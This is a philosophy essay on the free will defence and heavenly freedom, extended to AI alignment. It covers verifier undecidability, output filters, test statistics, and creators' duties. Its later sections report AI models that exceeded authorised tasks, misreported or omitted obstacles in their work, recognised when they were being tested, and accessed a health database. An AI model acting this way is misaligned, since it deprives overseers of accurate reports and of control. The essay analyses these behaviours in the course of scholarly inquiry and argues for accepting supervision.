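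God has external and internal freedom but lacks logical freedom, because he is wholly good in every possible world. Since God lacks nothing worth having, Smith concludes that logical freedom adds nothing of value to the other two. Smith finds no difference between God and creatures that would prevent a creature from having the same combination. A good God would therefore have created only people who are externally and internally free and who do right in every possible world where they exist. There would then be no moral evil, and since there is, Smith concludes that God does not exist.

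Smith goes further than Mackie by describing people who are unable to do wrong, rather than people who could do wrong but never do. But he does not rely on compatibilism, since he supposes that no causes determine what his people do.

Pruss replies in *The Essential Divine Perfection Objection to the Free Will Defense* with the example of Patricia, a creature who does right in every possible world where she exists. If God creates Patricia, it follows that she exists and therefore lives a wholly good life. God's act of creating her is external to her and guarantees her good life, so she lacks external freedom. Nobody created God, so no such act guarantees his goodness, and this is the difference between God and creatures that Smith could not find.

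One objection is that perhaps God did not choose to make Patricia, and a chance process produced her when it might have produced someone called Fred. Pruss answers that the chance lies wholly outside her. It settles only whether she exists, and if she does, her good life follows. God also could not say that he merely foresaw her goodness, as Pruss said on Plantinga's behalf about Curley's bribe. If God's own goodness required him to create only faultless people, he would be creating Patricia so that she would live well.

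This is a good answer for anyone who thinks that people aren't free when an outside cause guarantees what they do. Compatibilists disagree, but they already have Flew's argument and hardly need Smith's.

The answer changes what a defender of free will can say about the value of freedom. A God who cannot do wrong lacks Plantinga's "significant" freedom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Divine Freedom* points out. If the power to do wrong were valuable in itself, God would lack something valuable. So the theist has to say that the value lies in being the source of one's own conduct. On this view, God is the source of his conduct by nature, but creatures can be the source of theirs only if God leaves it open whether they will do right. This is more believable than valuing the power to do wrong, but the theist must still explain why goodness that comes from a creature's maker is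 so much worse than goodness that comes from the creature herself that avoiding it justifies the risk of murder.

### Bonnie Chance

Wes Morriston doubts that having no creator is enough to make God free. He imagines a finite person, Bonnie Chance, who comes into existence by pure chance and whose nature prevents her from ever choosing what she sees to be less than the best. Nobody made her, but Morriston thinks she does not act freely, because she is "stuck" with her nature. God did not choose his nature either, so Morriston concludes that God is not morally free.

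Talbott (2009), in *God, Freedom, and Human Agency*, disagrees about both Bonnie and God. He says that if Bonnie is a rational agent who sees what is best and does it on her own judgement, her actions are her own, however she came to exist, and he asks, "What further freedom could a rational agent possibly desire to have?" He also denies that God's nature makes God's choices in place of God. Bonnie can be distinguished from her character because she might have had a different one, but God could not have been less than perfectly good, so there is no God apart from his goodness for that goodness to constrain.

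Both views give Mackie some help. If Morriston is right, the goodness that believers worship is not free, and Mackie can ask why God did not give creatures more of it. If Talbott is right, Bonnie is free and faultless though she was never able to do wrong, and the only obstacle to a world of people like her is that God would have to make them. It would be strange if she were free when she appeared by accident but not when someone good created her on purpose. Fischer found it similarly strange that a maker's intention could take away Ernie's responsibility.

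Pruss avoids this oddity, because on his account the woman who appears by chance is not free either. Something that came before her settled how she would live, whether or not anyone planned it. But on this account, only God can be both free and unable to do wrong from the beginning. God's case shows that unfailing goodness can be free in a being that nothing produced, but Mackie needs it to be free in people whom God produced.

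### Why the saints are a harder case

The saints are creatures, so Pruss's distinction between God and Patricia does not exempt them. Sennett's *Is There Freedom in Heaven?* (1999) presents their case as a dilemma. If people in heaven are free, then either evil might arise there or God can have free creatures and also guarantee that there will be no evil. If they are not free, then God is willing to do without freedom in the best place there is, and it is hard to see why he could not have done without it on earth.

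In *Salvation in Heaven?* (2004), Nagasawa, Oppy and Trakakis turn the second half of this dilemma into an argument against theism. Heaven necessarily contains no evil, so on a libertarian view it contains no freedom to choose between right and wrong. Yet it contains the greatest goods, so God could have created a domain with those goods and no evil, and a perfect being would have created only that. A theist might say that earth adds the good of freedom. But believers usually hold that the goods of heaven are incomparably greater than any on earth, and in that case earth adds evils and almost no further good.

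John Donnelly accepts that the saints can sin and says that those who sinned would face "eviction from Heaven". Pawl and Timpe reject this with an argument from Augustine. If two people enjoy the same happiness but only one knows it will last for ever, that one is happier, so a heaven that someone might lose is not complete happiness.

Perhaps instead God knows what each saint would freely do in any situation, and puts them only in situations where they would do right. Pawl and Timpe compare this to a wife who knows when her husband would be unfaithful and always keeps him out of those circumstances. He is never unfaithful, but this does not make him a better man. If God uses this method in heaven, Mackie can also ask why God did not use it on earth.

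Nagasawa and colleagues admit that a follower of Plantinga could answer that everyone might suffer from transworld depravity and still live the last part of their lives without fault. God might then be able to have a faultless heaven after a sinful earth, but not a history that is faultless throughout. This is consistent, but it would be an extraordinary coincidence if billions of people could be relied on to do right for eternity but not for their first seventy years.

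### A character one has formed

Pawl and Timpe prefer an explanation on which it is no coincidence that the saints never sin. In their example, Teresa cannot bring herself to swindle a homeless shelter to pay for a luxurious holiday. She might have done it earlier in her life, but she has since formed a character that keeps her from seeing the holiday as a reason to do it. Pawl and Timpe say that they themselves could not torture a child for a nickel. On their view, a person's character affects what she counts as a reason and how heavily she weighs it, and in heaven every sin will be as unthinkable as these acts are. The saints are still free, because they formed their characters through earlier choices in which they could have chosen otherwise.

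Sennett's solution is similar, but he thinks the saints' characters determine everything they do. Pawl and Timpe think some choices remain open, such as whether to sing in the choir or play the harp, or whether to pray for all one's descendants or for one friend. Nothing determines which a saint will choose, and none of the options is wrong. The saints thus resemble Cowan's people, except that the saints acquired their horror of evil, while God gave Cowan's people theirs.

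Some philosophers doubt that freedom can be inherited from earlier choices. Sennett says that a man who is rude from habit is to blame for his rudeness, although he can no longer help it, because he freely developed the habit. But if a saint in heaven cannot be unkind, all the credit for ten thousand years of kindness there may seem to belong to the saint's life on earth. Matheson (2017), in *Tracing and heavenly freedom*, argues that Pawl and Timpe's account is untenable and holds that the redeemed are able to sin. Kittle, in *Heavenly freedom, derivative freedom, and the value of free choices*, finds Matheson's argument inconclusive but thinks its basic point can be strengthened. If freedom cannot be inherited, theists face Sennett's dilemma again.

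### Why not create saints?

If the saints are free even though their characters keep them from sinning, God could apparently have given everyone such a character from the start. Michael Martin asked in 1997 why God did not make a world that is "heavenly in its entirety". Pawl and Timpe imagine a world exactly like ours from just after the Last Judgement onwards, but with no earlier history. Its inhabitants would have the same characters as our saints, and would sing and pray as they do. But God would have determined their characters, so Pawl and Timpe conclude that they would not be free. They hold that a creature whose character rules out sin is free only if she was free at some earlier time when her character allowed it. God could give us perfect characters now, they say, but not while keeping us free.

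Pawl and Timpe's account does not require anyone to have sinned. Teresa had to be able to steal, but she could have formed the same character without stealing anything. The account therefore allows a faultless free life, but it does not give God a way to ensure one, because the choices that form a person's character must be open.

Cowan objected in 2011 that, from a compatibilist's point of view, requiring this character-forming history of creatures but not of God begs the question. Pawl and Timpe (2013), in *Heavenly Freedom*, replied that God has his character essentially, does not change and is not in time, so he could not have formed it at an earlier time. They add that, on some views, God and his character are identical. These reasons explain why God could not have formed his character, but not why his goodness is free even though he did not. To explain that, Pawl and Timpe need something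 like Pruss's point that God's character does not come from anyone else.

Nagasawa and colleagues deny that a person's history could matter so much. Suppose God makes an exact duplicate of Teresa in heaven. The two women have the same thoughts and cares, but on this account Teresa acts freely and her duplicate does not. Nagasawa and colleagues find it very plausible that an exact duplicate of someone capable of free action is also capable of free action.

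Some facts about people depend on their history. An exact duplicate of a widow is not a widow, since she has never had a husband. Freedom might be like this, and a libertarian who thinks that Ernie is unfree because of how he began already holds something similar. The duplicate's kindness would then differ from the original's only in not being her own work. That may be a real loss, but it is strange for Christians to put such a high value on producing one's own goodness, since they traditionally regard goodness as a gift of God's grace. Pawl and Timpe reply that grace can play an important part in forming a character so long as the person freely cooperates.

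### How much of the work must be ours?

Hardly anyone seems to die with a character that excludes every sin, and Nagasawa and colleagues doubt that anyone ever has. Sennett suggests that God completes a person's character at death. By trying all our lives to become good, we are "giving God permission to fill in the gap". Nagasawa and colleagues answer that God needs no permission, and that if he can supply part of a character without taking away freedom, he can supply all of it.

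Sennett could say that permission makes a difference. A drinker who asks a doctor to remove his craving is in a different position from one whom the doctor treats without asking. But then God could offer every eighteen-year-old the character of a saint. Those who accepted would have given their permission, and there would be far fewer murders. Pawl and Timpe have a better explanation of how people's characters are completed after death, in which souls continue to form their own characters in purgatory. But only Christians who believe in purgatory can use it.

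Pawl and Timpe's example of the nickel also raises a difficulty, because it is doubtful that either of them was ever able to torture a child for five cents. Children who grow up among decent people usually find the idea horrible long before they make any choices that could form their characters. If so, their horror does not come from their own free choices, and by Pawl and Timpe's standard they do not freely refrain from torture. Yet we do not think they have missed anything. God could have given everyone an equal horror of murder and left them to form the rest of their characters by deciding whether to lie or to keep a clerk's overpayment. This would have limited what people could make of themselves, but good parents limit their children in the same way, and we think well of them for it.

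Nagasawa and colleagues ask whether people who die as babies go to heaven and, if so, whether they can act freely there. Many Christians believe they do go to heaven. If they grow up there free and unable to sin, God has given some people what Pawl and Timpe say he cannot give anyone. If they are never free, heaven contains people who are perfectly happy without freedom. A theist who rejects both results can say that these children too must pass through a time when they can do wrong, but she would then have to believe that a dead infant might still sin.

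## An AI built to choose well

Pawl and Timpe say that God could not create saints directly, because a character that came from him would not be the saint's own. Engineers who build artificial intelligence don't share this concern. They want systems that choose well from the day of release, and would willingly give them a good character directly. Mackie used a machine as an example in the last pages of his 1955 paper, to raise a problem about God's power.

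### The mechanic's machine

Mackie thought that theists who appeal to free will must say that God cannot control the wills he has made. So Mackie asks whether an omnipotent being can make things that it cannot afterwards control. If it can, as soon as it makes them there is something it cannot do, and it is no longer omnipotent. If it can't, there is already something it cannot make. Mackie calls this the paradox of omnipotence.

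Mackie argues that the question of whether God can make things he cannot control is meaningful, unlike a request for a round square. It makes sense to say that a human mechanic has made a machine he cannot control, so if the question is hard to answer about God, the difficulty must come from the idea of omnipotence.

Nobody thinks that machines have free will, so the paradox also troubles theists who believe that God determines everything. Mackie imagines one of them answering that a maker always determines how his creation will act. A mechanic determines what his machine does by choosing its materials and structure, though he may not foresee the results, because he does not know everything about either. God knows everything about his creatures, so he both determines and foresees what they do. Mackie grants this but replies that the question is whether God can still control his creatures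 after making them. A man who releases the brake of a lorry at the top of a hill determines its course, and may even have calculated where it will crash, but he cannot stop it.

Mackie finds a solution in constitutional law. The British parliament is sovereign, so it can pass any law. Could it forbid all later parliaments to nationalise the banks and to repeal the ban? If it could, later parliaments would not be sovereign, and if it could not, the present one is not. Mackie distinguishes laws about what people may do from laws about what parliament may do. A parliament with unlimited authority over parliament's own powers could take away its successors' authority over banking. So we cannot consistently say both that today's parliament has this authority and that every later parliament will be able to pass any ordinary law.

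Mackie treats God's power in the same way. First-order omnipotence is unlimited power to act, and second-order omnipotence is unlimited power to decide what powers things have. God could always have unlimited power to act, but then nothing else would ever act independently of him. Or he could once have had unlimited power to assign powers and used it to make people independent, but his own power would have been limited from then on. Mackie concludes that no being that continues through time can be omnipotent in every sense. A theist could avoid this by placing God outside time, but then it would be meaningless to say that God made people's wills and afterwards could not control them.

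Johnston's God, who gives up the power to interfere with the spirits he creates, has used his second-order omnipotence in this way. A theist who wants God to stay omnipotent can instead say that God cannot make anything beyond his control, and deny that this is a limit. Other makers can without contradiction make things they cannot control, but an *omnipotent* maker can no more do so than a man can throw himself a surprise party. This is a good answer to the paradox, but it brings back the question the theist wanted to avoid. If God can control every will, why did he let Edgar choose to poison his uncle?

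No such paradox arises for engineers, since they are not omnipotent. The developers of a large neural network do not write its rules one by one. They choose a structure and a body of examples, and a training procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well. These choices determine what the system will do, but the developers often cannot foresee it. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's aims and conduct match what its designers, or morality, require. As with people, a faultless AI might be possible even if nobody could ensure that a particular system was faultless.

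### Could an AI always do right?

A program that only prints "good morning" never does wrong, but only because it has no opportunity to. It is like the innocent automata that theists thought less valuable than free people. A parallel to the people Mackie describes would have to be an AI that could respond wrongly on many occasions but never does.

An AI that answers messages of 125 characters, at eight bits per character, could receive 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different messages. If every message has at least one right response, a table that pairs each message with a right response would describe an AI that never responds wrongly. Nobody could write out this table, since it would have far more lines than there are atoms in the observable universe, but it involves no contradiction. Mackie's step from one right choice to a right choice every time is easy here, because the response on one line does not restrict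 the response on any other.

The messages will not always contain everything that matters. Edgar might ask which dose of a heart medicine is dangerous, in exactly the words a careful nurse would use. The table has to give both the same response. If it answers, Edgar's uncle may die, and if it refuses, the nurse's patient may. An AI that always did right, given what it could know, might therefore still help a murderer, as an honest chemist might. This did not matter to Mackie, because everyone in the world he imagined did right, so no one would deceive the chemist. But AI developers have to deal with people like Edgar, and they usually want their systems to avoid causing harm as well as to be blameless.

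### Would it be free?

The table also does not seem to choose anything, let alone choose freely. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets out three conditions that he takes to be jointly necessary and sufficient for free will, in people and machines alike:

- Intentional agency, which means acting towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities, which means having different courses of action to choose from.
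- Causal control, which means that the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List's example of causal control is a man who raises his arm in a committee because he intends to vote yes. He would not have raised it without that intention, and he would raise it again if he had the same intention in similar circumstances. A description of every neuron in his brain is too detailed to explain the vote in this way. List thinks that an AI system has the same kind of control if its representations and goals explain its actions better than its underlying algorithm does. The table is not free on this test, because nothing in it functions as a belief or a goal.

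The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system is intentional if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and goals to it. List takes the success of such explanations only as evidence that a system really is an agent, much as the success of explanations that mention gravity is evidence that gravity exists. He does not ascribe free will to a chess computer, because we can explain it equally well as a mechanism that moves between positions by a fixed rule. A mechanical explanation of a sufficiently complex AI system may be infeasible in practice. List doesn't claim that any existing system has free will.

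Having alternative possibilities is the hardest condition for a machine that runs on deterministic algorithms to meet. List answers that what is possible depends on the level of description. Suppose an AI is working on a report and comes across a private file. We could describe the AI as wanting to finish the report and believing that the file would help. Many arrangements of bits in the computer fit this description, and perhaps the AI would open the file in some cases and ask permission in others. The exact arrangement allows only one outcome, but the description in terms of beliefs and goals allows both. List thinks the level of beliefs and goals is the relevant one for free will.

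Libertarians will not accept this, because the computer is always in some exact arrangement that allows only one result. A less detailed description may leave both results open only because it leaves something out. List denies that the extra detail is relevant, because we find choice only at the level of agents. He also notes that almost 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey called themselves compatibilists, which means many of them do not think deterministic hardware rules out free will.

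A perfectly aligned AI is a harder case for List's account. If it is so firmly honest that it would ask permission whatever the arrangement of its bits, only one outcome is possible even when we describe the AI in terms of its beliefs and goals. List's remarks about Luther suggest a reply. Luther could have recanted, List says, but only by abandoning his values, which he was not prepared to do. Likewise, List's friends can predict that he will order a non-alcoholic drink, but he still chooses it. This seems right, but it makes the firmly honest AI free because it would act differently if it had different values, which is close to what Flew said in 1955 about Murdo's marriage.

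List also argues that we cannot explain a choice without mentioning the options the agent chose between. But an explanation can mention an option that was never open to the agent. For example, a chess computer considers thousands of moves it is certain not to make.

Sven Nyholm, whom List quotes, objects that we should not think of such machines as acting on their own, since people "initiate, supervise, and manage" what they do. List replies that a system may exercise choice even if it does so only when someone activates it, just as a hibernating animal has agency that is dormant for part of the year. He also imagines a military drone that watches a coastline for a long time and responds to threats nobody had defined in advance. Nyholm is probably right about a system that someone checks at every step. But if being started and supervised by someone else always ruled out acting on one's own,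 no creature of the traditional God could act on its own either.

According to List, Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders hold that free will requires special internal states that only humans, and perhaps superhuman beings, have. List agrees that AI systems are unlikely to have such states but does not think free will requires them. He holds that moral responsibility requires moral thinking as well as free will, so great apes may be free without being responsible. He also separates free will from consciousness, so a machine could be free without experiencing anything.

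This makes it easier for an AI to be free but harder to see why its freedom would be valuable. Theists thought God should accept some cruelty for the sake of free people, but hardly anyone would accept a single theft for the sake of an unconscious machine that met List's three conditions. An AI could meet all three and always do right. It would then be what Mackie said God could have made, in a sense of "free" that compatibilists accept. Whether its design would deprive it of freedom is the same question Mele raised about Ernie.

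### No test for every system

Even if an always-good AI is possible, its makers would need a way to know they had built one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, divide this problem into outer alignment, which means specifying the right goal, and inner alignment, which means getting the system to pursue that goal. A model without inner alignment might do what its developers want during training and something else after its release. Melo and colleagues set outer alignment aside by assuming a perfect judge, a program that takes any input and output and returns "true" if the output is acceptable.

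Melo and colleagues then argue that there could not be a verifier, a program that correctly reports, for every AI system, whether the judge would approve of everything that system would ever do. Suppose someone has written one. A programmer could take a well-behaved AI and add a copy of the verifier, so that on one particular message the new system runs the verifier on its own code. If the verdict is "aligned", the system gives an unacceptable answer, and if the verdict is "misaligned", it gives an acceptable one, so the verdict is wrong either way.

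Melo and colleagues compare the verifier to a library catalogue that lists, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author writes that she will look up her own book and do the opposite of what is listed, so no entry for it could be correct.

Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will stop or run for ever. In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which we can apply to alignment. Suppose a well-behaved AI has to run some unrelated program to the end before it answers anything. If that program stops, the AI behaves well afterwards, and if it never stops, the AI never answers. If we assume that an AI that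 never answers doesn't count as aligned, then a verifier that could always tell whether the AI was aligned could also tell whether the unrelated program stops, which Turing proved impossible. If a silent AI does count as aligned, the proof starts with a badly behaved AI instead.

Strictly, these theorems are about machines with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a larger computer could check them all. Melo and colleagues answer that the larger computer would have to be vastly larger and would itself need checking.

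The theorem rules out any single method for determining whether a system is aligned that works on every system. It leaves open whether a particular system is aligned and whether someone can prove it. Mackie's determinist says that a mechanic fails to foresee his machine's actions because he does not know everything about its materials and structure. But a programmer can know every instruction in a program and still have no general method for finding out whether it will ever stop.

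God would not have this excuse. Every program either stops or does not, and an omniscient being would know which without running a verifier. He could not print a correct entry on whether the author would write a sequel if she had resolved to read it and do the opposite, but he could know what she would do and keep it to himself.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* offers a proof of a broader claim, that the behavior of any formal AI system expressive enough for general intelligence is undecidable and irreducible, so no general method or shortcut can predict it. This is plausible for a system that can run any program it receives, because predicting its behavior would include predicting whether each of those programs stops. But it does not follow that such a system must do wrong, and its makers could choose to build something less powerful.

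### Building from parts that work

Melo and colleagues draw a similar conclusion. They say engineers should start with components that provably have the property they want and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it, rather than build a system first and try to verify it later. Their main example is the property of always stopping. One layer of an ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations, so it always finishes, and so do a hundred layers.

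It is much less clear that good conduct can be built up like this. An AI might tell one caller that a family is away for the weekend and another that the spare key is under a flowerpot. Each answer could be harmless by itself, but if the callers are partners, they can burgle the house. Answers that are each right may be wrong together, as with the three friends and the two-seat car. Nobody has a list of operations that provably keep a system's conduct good.

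If a system always finishes, though, Melo and colleagues can offer a simpler guarantee. The judge checks each answer before it goes out, and if the judge does not approve it, the user gets a fixed, acceptable answer instead. The system as a whole then never gives an answer the judge would reject, even if the network inside it produces only such answers. The drawbacks are extra computation and some useless replies.

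This works like the God who lets Edgar poison the tea but makes the arsenic harmless. The filter changes only what reaches the world, whereas the imagined God Machine changes a murderer's mind. So the filter would not give Mackie the agents he asked for, who always choose well, but it might satisfy engineers who care only about the answers. Whether it works depends on the judge, and Melo and colleagues admit that defining the judge is the main difficulty. A judge that looks at one answer at a time would also pass both answers that helped the burglars.

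Loops can also remove the guarantee. A language model writes one piece of text at a time until it produces an end marker. It might never produce the marker, so developers limit the length of its output. But engineers also build agents by running the model in a larger loop, in which it plans, uses tools, looks at the results and continues. That loop might never end, and then the judge would have no finished result to assess. Melo and colleagues propose a counter that forces the whole system into a final state after a certain number of steps.

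They also propose giving the system a reason to stop. Let R(s) be the reward for reaching a state s, and C(t) the cost of having run for a time t. The system would maximise U(t, s) = R(s) − C(t), where C keeps rising and eventually exceeds every possible reward. For example, if finishing a task is worth 100 points and running for t hours costs 2ᵗ points, then after seven hours the cost is 128 points, which is more than the reward. Melo and colleagues compare a system with no such cost to the sorcerer's apprentice's enchanted broom, which keeps fetching water until it floods the house.

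The counter is much safer than the cost. A cost makes a system stop only if the system really pursues U, and whether a system pursues the goal its developers gave it is the inner alignment question that Melo and colleagues set out to answer. A counter outside the network works whatever goal the network pursues. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always stops need not be aligned, and that stopping only makes it possible in principle to check whether it is. Even then the check may be infeasible, as it would be if it had to cover all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ messages of 125 characters.

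### Three thousand clean trials

Developers can prove very little about a large neural network, so they test it. Suppose testers give an AI 3,000 independent tasks on which it could cheat, and it never does. If it cheats on one task in 1,000 on average, the probability of a clean record is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a higher rate of cheating makes a clean record even less likely. So the testers can be 95% confident that it cheats on no more than about one task in 1,000.

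If people then use the system for a million similar tasks, the testers' clean record is compatible with up to about 1,000 cases of cheating. There may be none, but the trials cannot establish that. To lower the limit to one case in a million tasks, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

The calculation also requires that the trials be independent and resemble real use. Three thousand versions of the same question provide little more evidence than one. If a system behaves better when it can detect a test, its test record is weak evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

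Developers can also mislead themselves by testing many versions of a system. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each of which cheats on average once in 1,000 tasks, and releases the first to complete 3,000 trials without cheating. Each version has about a 5% chance of passing, so there is about a 64% chance that at least one will. That version's clean record would be luck, and the company would need new trials to find that out.

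### A model that OpenAI held back

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* introduced a model of that name as the company's "most aligned". After an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI had built a test of what an AI does when it faces a difficult or impossible task. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases when OpenAI ran it without the safeguards it uses in its products. GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. That is a large improvement, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of trials. No failures in 100 trials would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and no failures in 3,000 with a rate of up to about 0.1%.

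Later that month OpenAI shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the company had seen more of what it called deceptive behaviour in this model than in the one before it. In some tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorised to perform without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off. A good result for one version therefore did not carry over to the next, even though the same company made both.

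OpenAI's decision resembles that of the God who creates only people he knows will do right, or the employer who hires only honest applicants. But God could know what Charles would do without creating him, whereas OpenAI had to build GPT-6.1 Astra and let it act to find out. Testing can itself do harm, and Rai reports that one of OpenAI's experimental models accessed an Australian health system's database.

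Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released another version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company had briefly paused training its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. This limited what the models could do, whether or not it changed their aims. In Mackie's terms, OpenAI was deciding what powers to act its models would have, and makers can decide this before they know whether the thing they are making is good.

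The new version also has faults. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's safety document, which reports that GPT-6.2 Astra performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to "omit known obstacles" when reporting its work. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which is a reason to trust the other results less. OpenAI released the model anyway, presumably because it judged it good enough for customers. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends it for customers' "hardest projects", where an unreported obstacle could matter a good deal.

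### What makers owe to what they make

Mackie's last step, from what God could have made to what a good God would have made, has a counterpart for human makers. Joshua Brecka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, suggests that we use our judgements about AI to check our judgements about God. In *Creatures and creators* (2025), he argues that if people created artificial general intelligence, they would come as close as humanity perhaps ever could to God's position as a creator. By artificial general intelligence he means future systems far beyond today's language models.

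Some philosophers think that people owe God worship, obedience or gratitude because he created them. Brecka points out that if we don't think an AI would owe us worship for creating it, this is some evidence that our own duty to worship God, if we have one, comes from something else. The comparison also applies to a creator's duties. If creating an AI would oblige us to promote its well-being, the problem of evil becomes more pressing, because God would seem to have the same duty to us. If God has no such duty, perhaps we would have none to the AI. Brecka does not say which is right, and he notes that God and human beings differ greatly, since human beings are not perfectly good.

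Mackie's question also applies to human makers. Suppose a company knows how to build an AI that will freely do right every time, but sells one that sometimes empties its customers' bank accounts. The company explains that it values the AI's freedom to choose between good and evil. Neither its customers nor a court would accept that defense. If we judge the company harshly only because it could have prevented the thefts without losing anything worth having, we should judge God just as harshly if he could have made people who always freely do right.

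A theist can answer that the company sells a tool, whereas God made people for their own sake. We usually think a child, unlike a tool, needs room to form its own character. This answer works for today's products if they have no experiences or interests of their own, but it would not work for an AI that was conscious and mattered as much as a person. If its makers could give it a firm horror of theft, it is hard to believe that they should leave this out so that it could develop one by itself, at the risk that it would rob people first. Parents teach their children not to steal without waiting to see whether they will become thieves.

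But makers could misuse the power to design such a being, because doing right is different from doing what one's makers want. Suppose a company designed a conscious AI to want nothing except to serve its owners, and to agree cheerfully when they decided to delete it. If asked, the AI would say it was content, and it might be telling the truth. Many people would still feel that the company had wronged it, as the hypnotist would wrong a patient by making her devoted to him. The company would have designed the AI's desires to benefit itself at the AI's expense. Giving the AI a horror of theft would be different, since that would protect other people and need not deprive the AI of anything it would have good reason to want.

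Makers who cannot ensure that an AI is good also have a reason to keep control of it that God would not have. An honest AI and one that is honest only during tests may look the same to them, so they need to be able to correct or switch off either. This can be unfair to the honest AI. But an honest county treasurer accepts an audit, even though she knows she has taken nothing, because the auditors have no other way to find out. An AI that always chose well could accept supervision for the same reason, at least until its makers had a better way to tell the two kinds of AI apart.
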